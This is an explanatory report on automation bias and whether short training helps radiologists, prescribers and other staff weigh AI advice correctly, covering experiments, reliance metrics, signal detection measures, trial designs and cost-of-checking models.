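# Does short training help people make better decisions with AI tools in high-stakes work?

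## Automation bias and what short training is meant to change

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it among radiologists, prescribers and other people who work with software that is usually right. Employers who bring AI tools into high-stakes work often try to counter it with short training: a warning, a tutorial or a brief course meant to help staff catch the AI's mistakes.

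A radiologist who reads screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with AI support sees markers over the areas that the software rates as suspicious. If the software misses a cancer and marks nothing, the image looks to her like the hundreds of other unmarked images that came from healthy women. To catch the cancer, she has to search the image as thoroughly as she would without the software, and then trust her own reading over the software's.

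Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, put ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme in her position. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI product. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. An eye tracker also showed their gaze settling on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47).

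The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing cases so that the software was wrong on 28 of the 60. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports two other limits that they acknowledge: they used one vendor's product, and the readers had little practice with AI support. The drop in an ordinary clinic may be much smaller. Still, a typical reader in the group had found most of these same cancers without the software six weeks earlier.

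### The basic terms

The cancers that the readers missed once they had the AI are omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard code for classifying what a breast image shows. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, these numbers do not transfer directly to practice, because the researchers only pretended that the suggestions came from an AI product, and 12 of the 40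 suggestions in the main set were wrong.

Experience gave fuller protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings with or without the AI. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that senior staff are safe from automation bias.

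In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found both kinds of error in a simplified flight simulation. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could fail and the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

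Complacency means checking or monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A pilot who stops glancing at the engine gauges because a monitoring system announces any fault is complacent even on a flight where nothing breaks. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, and the definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* requires that the poor monitoring also lead to a failure. Separating checking from its outcome is useful for judging training, because a course might get people to check more without improving their decisions. Complacency and automation bias overlap a good deal. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on both, offers a single model for the two, and ties complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

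Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. Observers can count instances of it, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour, separate from trust, which is an attitude. The distinction matters in practice because a worker may finish a course saying she trusts AI less and still accept the same wrong answers. Leaving a scan unmarked is also advice, so a radiologist who misses an abnormality because the AI didn't mark it is over-relying, just as she would be if she followed a false marker.

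How often people accept a computer's wrong advice varies with the task. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to needless drug treatment. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a Milan study in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations about a third of the time.

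Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting AI advice that is right. Five radiology societies call this tendency algorithmic aversion in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for simulated patients, using software that raised alerts about dangerous prescriptions. Every scenario included one drug that the patient should not have had. When the software correctly flagged that drug, students still overrode the alert in 8.3% of scenarios.

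Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A student in the prescribing simulation would show it by looking up both drugs, then dropping the dangerous one that was correctly flagged and prescribing the safe one that was falsely flagged. This takes discrimination, the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong, which is distinct from how sceptical a person is overall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, shows that discrimination can be weak. The advice was right in 75% of trials, and participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice (20.8% and 9.7% of all trials). Different displays changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

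Training could easily have the same result. A course that makes people suspicious of everything the AI produces will reduce over-reliance but also increase under-reliance. Researchers have formulas for reliance partly to detect this.

### What counts as short training

Short training is instruction that people receive once, before they use a system. It lasts from a few minutes of reading to about 20 hours.

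The shortest form of training is a warning, in a sentence or two, that the system makes mistakes. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts had occasionally been incorrect and that they "should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-aided hiring, tested the effect of telling people about system errors by comparing those who were told with a control group. A written explanation takes perhaps a page or two to cover what the system does, what data it learned from and how often it errs. A tutorial shows the system in use, on video or through worked examples on screen. In a workshop, an instructor spends some hours taking a group through cases and answering questions. A course of up to about 20 hours can include all of these, along with exercises and a test.

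The content of training matters at least as much as its length. The short video in the prescribing experiment showed alerts working correctly. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten mammograms on which every AI suggestion was right. Neither team meant this as a cure for automation bias, but an employer's product demonstration could take much the same form, and a worker who has seen only correct output has been taught to trust it.

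Courses also differ in how closely they fit the job. An AI literacy course teaches in general terms how AI systems work, where they fail and how to question their output. A physician taking one might learn that a language model can give a fluent, confident answer that is false, and practise checking its answers against clinical guidelines. Task-specific training covers one system used for one job, including the errors it makes there. The radiologist would see examples of the kinds of cancer that her own clinic's software tends to leave unmarked. Either kind of course can include error practice, in which people work with a system, encounter its mistakes and learn afterwards which answers were wrong.

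General knowledge carries over from one tool to the next, but a radiologist who has only that must still work out which unmarked images deserve a longer look. Task-specific knowledge gives her something to look for, but it can become outdated. Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in the AI's performance after a software update. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test the system on its own patients' images, which a one-time course cannot replace.

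In the Radiological Society of North America press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch suggested countering automation bias by showing users how confident the system is, making them feel accountable for their decisions, and teaching them how the system reasons. Only the teaching counts as short training, and his team's experiment did not test it.

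### Why employers reach for a course

A course takes little time compared with alternatives such as working more slowly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no AI markers and 34 seconds on a case with four or more. The gap reflects the number of markers rather than deliberate double-checking, so it is only a rough guide to how much time more careful reading would add. But nine extra seconds a case add up to 20 hours over 8,000 cases. A reader takes a 20-hour course once, while slower reading keeps adding time for as long as the clinic uses the tool.

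Adding a second reader costs even more. Where two radiologists read every mammogram, AI could replace one of them, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes, which is attractive partly because radiologists are in short supply. Hiring a second person to catch the AI's errors would undo that saving. The vendor could instead redesign the tool, for example by lowering the score at which it places a marker. Fewer cancers would then go unmarked, but readers would see more markers, and cases with more markers took longer to read.

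Human review is often the main safeguard against AI error. A hospital can accept software that misses some cancers if a radiologist will find them. This depends on the radiologist overruling the AI when it is wrong, and the radiology societies' joint statement acknowledges that automation bias can damage people's ability to oversee AI. If an afternoon's workshop restored that ability, it would be very good value. If it did not, the safeguard would be mostly nominal, and the hospital might put off introducing slower reading or a second reader because everyone had taken the course. An employer may also have a legal duty to train staff, which is a reason to run a course whether or not it improves decisions.

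### Help, harm and the effect of training

People who discuss training often conflate three questions: whether AI helps the worker, whether wrong AI advice harms the worker, and whether training changes either effect. This report is about the third question, which evidence on the first two cannot answer.

AI can help overall and still do harm in the cases where it errs. The students whom Skitka gave a monitoring aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it, even though they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag. In the prescribing simulation, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no software, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. In mammography, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (announced in RSNA, 2025) found that radiologists reading 150 examinations,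 half of them with cancer, separated the two groups better with AI than without. That improvement is compatible with the steep drop that Taib and colleagues measured on cancers the software missed.

Wrong advice does not always do harm. On the 14 cases where the software marked a cancer that was not there, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. Every reader did the unaided round first, so seeing the cases a second time may explain part of the rise. Still, a course for these readers that focused on the danger of false markers would have addressed the smaller problem.

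To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to compare trained and untrained people of similar skill who work with the same AI on the same cases, some with right advice and some with wrong. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues had no untrained group, since all 120 students watched the video and were told to double-check. They still prescribed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios when the software failed to flag it, compared with 49.1% when they had no software, and they withheld a safe drug after a false alert in 64.3%. The warning did not eliminate automation bias, but the experiment cannot show whether the students would have done worse without it.

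A warning alone may do little, and some researchers doubt that training can prevent automation bias at all. The students in the flight simulation already believed that their aid could be wrong, so telling them again would have added nothing. On average they estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed its wrong instructions about two times in three.

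## How reliance on AI advice is measured

A course against automation bias works if people who take it handle right and wrong AI advice better than they would have without it. Most researchers study this with a two-step design. A participant examines a case and records an answer, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Psychologists used the same sequence to study how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them had participants answer in two or more steps.

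### The two-step table

The participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. The table below sorts 100 invented cases in which a radiologist decides whether a mammogram needs follow-up. Her first answer is right in 70 cases, and the AI's advice is right in 80.

| Own answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name by final answer | Name by what the person did with a disagreement | Cases |
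|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | 60 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 4 |
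| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | 10 |

Both sets of names come from the review by Raees and Papangelis. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the names for disagreements in 2023, because a final answer that matches the AI's may only mean that the person already thought the same. For example, the radiologist had missed the ten cases in the bottom row before the AI gave its advice, but counting by final answers would class them as over-reliance.

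Researchers turn the table into rates:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 8/80 = 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | own wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong own answer and right advice | 12/20 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right own answer and wrong advice | 6/10 = 60% |
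| Switch fraction | answers changed to match the AI ÷ all cases where the own answer and the advice differed | 16/30 = 53% |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI ÷ all cases | 86/100 = 86% |

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces Schemmer's definitions of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that both would ideally equal 1, meaning that people always take the AI's answer when only the AI is right and always keep their own when only they are right. The switch fraction combines these two situations, so a high value can mean that people corrected their mistakes or that they gave up right answers for wrong ones.

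For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) ÷ (advice − own answer)

A physician who puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.25. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction inverted, which would give 4 here. Both versions measure how far the advice moved someone, but not whether the move was an improvement.

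Papers can also use the same word for different formulas. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, the radiologist's over-reliance is 4 out of 30, or 13%, compared with 70% in the table above. Anyone comparing two training experiments has to check the denominators before concluding that one course did better.

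Relative self-reliance does not count one benefit that training could have. A good course might prompt the radiologist to search an unmarked image again and find a cancer that both she and the AI had missed. This case would fall in the row "wrong, wrong, right", which the measure excludes. The plain acceptance rate for wrong advice would reflect it, so a study should report both measures.

### What one-step designs lose

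In a one-step design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design, some of them alongside a two-step version. Researchers can still count how often people accept right and wrong advice, but without a first answer they cannot calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice or either of Schemmer's rates. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the human one. Researchers using a one-step design cannot tell whether the two differed in a given case, because they never see the answer the person would have given without the advice.

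Researchers can get some idea of how people would have answered without AI by first having them read the same cases unaided, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. They can also have a separate group work without AI, which gives the average unaided answer to each case but not what a particular person would have said.

Writing down an answer before seeing the advice, as the two-step design requires, may itself change how people treat that advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which used the two-step table to test a tutorial, lists this procedure among the known ways of reducing over-reliance. A radiologist whose software displays its markers as soon as the image opens doesn't get this protection. An experiment that makes everyone answer first may therefore find less over-reliance than there would be in her clinic, and so leave less for a training course to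 improve.

People seem to hold on to an answer once they have one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos, with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. The 80% does not by itself show good judgement, because someone who rarely changes her mind will resist most wrong advice without recognising it as wrong.

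By a rough estimate from the same figures, people made more wrong decisions by rejecting correct advice than by giving up a correct answer for wrong advice. The AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The first mistake led to a wrong decision in about 14% of all cases, and the second in less than 3%. Training people like these to be more sceptical of AI would therefore address the less common mistake.

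Neither design works well for chatbots. A physician may ask a language model several questions, accept one diagnosis, ignore another and reword the rest, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text appears in the user's final answer, tracking the model's influence from turn to turn, and planting errors to see whether users catch them. Planting errors comes closest to measuring the acceptance rate for wrong advice, because the researcher knows in advance which statement is false.

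### From acceptance rates to accuracy

For a yes/no task, two acceptance rates and the AI's own accuracy are enough to calculate how often the person decides correctly. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the acceptance rate for right advice and b the acceptance rate for wrong advice. A person can reach a correct decision by accepting right advice, which happens in p·a of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1−p)·(1−b). Adding them gives

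accuracy = p·a + (1−p)·(1−b)

The equation holds only when there are two options. A physician choosing among ten diagnoses may reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and pick another wrong one, so her accuracy would be lower than the equation gives.

Take an AI that is right 80% of the time, and staff who accept 95% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82%. Two different courses might then change their behaviour as follows:

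| | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice accepted (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 70% | 82% |
| After a course that makes staff more sceptical of everything | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 93% | 50% | 84.4% |

The sceptical staff accept fewer wrong answers than before, so a study that reported only over-reliance would make their course look successful, even though the course lowered their accuracy by six points. This is a real risk, because only eight of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported under-reliance, while 13 reported over-reliance.

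Comparing accuracy before and after gives a simple test. Training pays only if

(1−p) × (fall in b) > p × (fall in a)

When 80% of the AI's advice is right (p = 0.8), a one-point drop in staff's acceptance of right advice lowers accuracy as much as a four-point drop in their acceptance of wrong advice raises it. The sceptical course lowered both acceptance rates by ten points, which added two points of accuracy but took away eight, for a net loss of six. The course that helped staff tell right advice from wrong added four points and took away 1.6, for a net gain of 2.4.

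The overall acceptance rate, which combines right and wrong advice, shows almost nothing about whether people can tell the two apart. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only right advice.

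Accuracy can also rise while over-reliance gets worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. Those with the plainest display accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, while those with the richest display accepted 77.4% of the correct advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) because it followed the AI more often and the AI was right three times out of four. It also caught fewer of the AI's errors, but an employer who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the richer display had helped people catch them.

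So far every mistake has counted the same. If accepting wrong advice costs w and rejecting right advice costs r, training pays only if

(1−p) × w × (fall in b) > p × r × (fall in a)

Even the sceptical course in the example is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In practice, the harm depends on what the advice was. A radiologist can miss a cancer by accepting a false all-clear or by dismissing a correct marker. A useful study of cancer screening therefore reports a and b separately for advice that flags a problem and advice that doesn't.

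### Sensitivity and response bias

The sceptical course and the course in discrimination both reduced b. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two kinds of change. If right advice is the signal and accepting advice counts as answering "yes", sensitivity is discrimination, or how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Response bias is how readily the person accepts advice, whether right or wrong.

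The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she accepts almost all of it or almost none.

Staff in the worked example start with a d′ of 1.12. The course in discrimination raises it to 1.48, while the sceptical course lowers it to 0.78. The sceptical course therefore makes staff slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more suspicious. If it had changed only their bias, staff who accepted 85% of right advice would have accepted about 47% of wrong advice. Their accuracy would then have been 78.7%, still below the 82% they started with.

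Signal detection theory also gives the best bias for a given AI. It measures bias with β: a person accepts advice when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the advice is right as if it is wrong. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the best β is (1−p)/p, where p is the probability that the AI is right. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, that is 0.25. The untrained staff have a β of about 0.30. Moving to 0.25 would mean accepting slightly more advice and would raise their accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A course that teaches only caution can therefore hardly help them unless accepting wrong advice is the worse mistake.

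The calculation needs a correction when someone accepts all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a person who accepts 12 out of 12 right recommendations scores 12.5/13, or 96%. The estimate is still rough with so few cases. If a participant sees only four pieces of wrong advice, a single decision changes b by 25 percentage points, so researchers can draw some conclusions about the group but few about any one participant.

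Berger and colleagues built a signal detection model of their ten datasets and found that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and used too little of it overall. From the two rates given earlier (34% of right opposing advice adopted and 20% of wrong), d′ comes to about 0.43. The team also tested a remedy that doesn't require people to tell right advice from wrong. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides where they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An employer considering a training course could compare it with this kind of workflow change, as well as with doing nothing.

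### Checking behaviour and trust

Researchers can't tell from a final decision whether a person checked the AI's advice. A radiologist who accepts a correct all-clear gets the same score whether she searched the scan carefully or only glanced at it. To study complacency, researchers therefore have to record what people do before they decide.

Researchers can log which information a person opens. In the prescribing simulation by Lyell and colleagues, a student who never opened the drug reference could not have used it to verify an alert. For language models, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions. They suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may indicate over-reliance even when the usual measures show no problem. This is a sensible warning sign, though an expert may know the answer without opening anything.

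Decision time is easier to record but harder to interpret, because a longer decision may reflect careful checking, confusion or a slow interface. The used-car experiment made participants view each listing for at least 20 seconds, which discourages careless clicking but also hides some of the differences in effort. Eye tracking, which Taib and colleagues used, shows where people looked, but someone can look straight at a tumour without recognising it. All of these measures can show that a course changed people's habits, but researchers need acceptance rates to find out whether the new habits helped them catch errors.

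Trust questionnaires are the easiest way to measure reliance, but they are also the weakest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to believe the AI correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. The scores correlated less with how often people used the AI's explanations (r = 0.26).

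Raees and Papangelis explain why trust and reliance can differ. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and they may rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Even if trust and reliance were perfectly correlated, an employer could only infer from trust how much staff follow the AI in general, but the employer wants to know whether they follow it at the right moments.

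Training makes questionnaires even less reliable, because people who have just spent an hour learning about the dangers of AI know how they are supposed to answer when asked how much they trust it.

### The comparison groups a study needs

A full test of a course compares trained and untrained people under three conditions: without AI, with right advice and with wrong advice. Researchers can show the same participants both right and wrong advice in random order, but they have to assign each person to either the trained or the untrained group, because nobody can take the course and then be tested as untrained.

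The groups without AI are needed because a course can improve people's skill at the job as well as their handling of advice. Suppose that training raises radiologists' accuracy on cases with wrong advice from 30% to 45%, and their accuracy on the same cases without AI from 60% to 70%. Ten of the 15 points may then come from better image reading. An employer would still welcome those ten points, but would be wrong to attribute most of the gain to reduced automation bias.

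The harm from wrong advice also has to be measured against how people do without AI, because AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases as people. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the second person, who had seen no advice, gave the right answer in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right but only 47% where it was wrong. People's low accuracy when the advice is wrong is therefore partly due to the cases being harder. Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case by inventing the advice, giving half the participants a right recommendation on a case and the other half a wrong one. However, invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real product.

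The results also depend on what the untrained group does during the training. If its members go straight to the task while the others spend an hour with an instructor, the trained group may do better only because its members have warmed up or feel observed. The comparison would be fairer if the untrained group spent that hour on something unrelated to AI errors. The choice of control group is disputed in one trial of physicians trained in AI.

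The choice of participants also matters. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and seven simulated the AI. Experiments with crowd workers can show that a type of course can change reliance, but these participants lack a clinician's knowledge to check the advice against, and no patient's life depends on their decisions.

### An unrealistic error rate

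Researchers usually make the AI err far more often than a product would, as Taib and colleagues did, because if software is wrong in 2% of cases, a participant has to work through 1,000 cases to see 20 errors.

The accuracy equation shows how much this can distort the evaluation of a course. The table uses the two courses from the worked example, with only the AI's accuracy changed.

| AI's accuracy | Effect of the sceptical course on accuracy | Effect of the course in discrimination |
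|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | +9 points |
| 80% | −6 points | +2.4 points |
| 95% | −9 points | −0.9 points |

In an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time, the course that teaches scepticism looks harmless, and the course that teaches people to tell right advice from wrong looks excellent. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, both courses make decisions worse if accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful. The small fall in acceptance of right advice, from 95% to 93%, now applies to nearly every case.

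Researchers can correct for this by putting the measured a and b into the equation with a realistic p. The correction assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which may not be true. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which early mistakes by an algorithm made people sceptical of its later advice. Participants who see an error every few minutes may become alert without any training, so the untrained group in an experiment could be more careful than untrained clinic staff who see one error a month.

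### Learning over repeated exposure

People change as they use a system, and most trials ignore this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with it in any way. They propose to estimate four effects at a given point in time:

- The global effect compares people who have had the AI for every decision so far with people who have never had it.
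- The immediate effect compares people who get the AI for the first time at that point with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI after using it throughout with people who never had it. A negative value means that their own skill has declined.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If an AI raises accuracy by six points on first use and habituation then lowers it by four, the global effect is a gain of two points. A trial that reported only the global effect would not show that the benefit was shrinking.

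Many trials randomise single decisions, so the same physician sees AI advice for some patients and not for others. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this gives a biased estimate of the global effect, meaning the effect of giving advice for every patient rather than none, whenever results steadily improve or worsen with exposure. A physician who gets advice for half her patients has only half as much practice with it as one who gets it for all of them, and what she learns from it may carry over to the patients she sees without it. The bias appeared in all three patterns they modelled: growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue, and gradually improving judgement about when to follow the AI.

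Their alternative is a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, some receive it at staggered dates and others lose it at staggered dates. Comparing these groups gives unbiased estimates of all four effects, provided that nobody retrains the algorithm during the trial. The design needs more people because fewer contribute to each comparison. Where few specialists are available, Wang and Baiocchi suggest the simpler design in which each person always or never has the AI, which measures only the global effect.

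The design tests the AI rather than a course, so a study of training would also have to randomise the course and follow both groups for weeks or months. The design's results could also help decide when to train people. If the AI does harm at first but experience corrects this, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before staff use the system on actual cases. If the AI helps at first but the benefit fades, they suggest regular supplementary sessions, because the problem develops with use. A test on the same day as a one-time course would be too early to detect that decline.

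## Why knowing that an AI errs may not change decisions

The students in Skitka's study followed most of their monitoring aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. Researchers attribute such behaviour to limited attention, the effort of checking, a lack of skill, or people forgetting what they had learned. Each explanation implies something different about what a course can achieve.

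### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency mainly through attention, because it appears when people have several tasks at once. A radiologist with a full worklist and a ringing phone has to neglect something, and will most likely neglect the part of the job that the software seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias depends on similar processes. Even when evidence against the AI is on the screen, a person who pays it too little attention will not notice the conflict.

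Learning that an AI makes mistakes does not give people more attention for checking its output. A radiologist who leaves a workshop convinced that the software misses cancers still has the same worklist and the same phone calls to answer. If limited attention is the main problem, a course should appear more effective in a quiet test room than in a busy clinic, and giving staff fewer simultaneous tasks should help more than warning them about AI errors.

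The review also contains the unqualified claim that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The claim rested on experiments published by 2010, chiefly simulator studies in which Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues told students and pilots about automation bias or instructed them to verify what the aid showed. Manzey had also worked on Bahner's training studies, which exposed trainees to system failures. A few brief interventions cannot show that no training works. A course that halved the number of errors would also not have "prevented" automation bias, but it would still be useful to a hospital.

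### The cost of checking

People may also skip a check because it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a worker believes that the AI's answer is wrong with probability q. If it is wrong, a check catches the error with probability d and avoids a loss of L. The check costs c in time and effort. It pays when

q · d · L > c

If q = 5%, d = 0.6, L = 1,000 and c = 20, the expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30. This is more than c, so she checks. If a new version of the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, the benefit falls to 6 and she stops checking. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d · L), or about 3.3%.

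| AI's error rate | Benefit of a check | Does she check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| 3% | 18 | No | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | 6 | No | 10 | 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, more errors get through because she no longer catches any. Even so, by her own figures, the total cost of checks and losses drops from 40 to 30 per case.

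*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out a version in which the worker also decides how long to check. Suppose she needs five minutes on average to find an existing error and ten to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then not worth her time below an error rate of 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI errs checks just long enough to let errors through in 0.85% of cases, so a better AI saves her time without making the finished work more accurate. That exact result depends on how errors turn up during a search, but in Lijo's model, believing that the AI errs less often never leads a worker to check more.

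People do respond to the stakes and to the effort of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 114 people solve difficult mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half. In a small exploratory study, the team made checking easier by showing the AI's path through the maze and colouring it blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this display accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

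The maze results show that over-reliance is partly a choice. However, the participants were online workers with little else at stake, and any of them could trace the path with enough effort. A radiologist already has strong reasons not to miss a cancer, so raising L further may change her behaviour much less.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant. A worker who stops checking at an error rate of 1% is not complacent if her figures are right. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, by Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, describes how engineers once set a similar standard for operators of automated systems. The engineers used a theorem from signal processing to calculate how often an operator needed to look at a gauge. If a gauge takes at least ten minutes to rise and fall,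 for example, the operator needs to check it about every five minutes. An operator who checks that often and still, by bad luck, misses a momentary fault has not been careless.

A truthful warning cannot make this worker resume checking, because she would do so only if she believed that the AI errs in more than 3.3% of cases, which is over three times the true rate.

One reply is that the loss a worker considers may be smaller than the loss to everyone affected. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs her own rewards and effort, which differ from her institution's. Suppose a missed error means a loss of 1,000 for her but 10,000 for the hospital and the patient. At an error rate of 1%, a check is worth 6 to her and 60 to them, so she has good reason to skip it even though they have good reason to want it.

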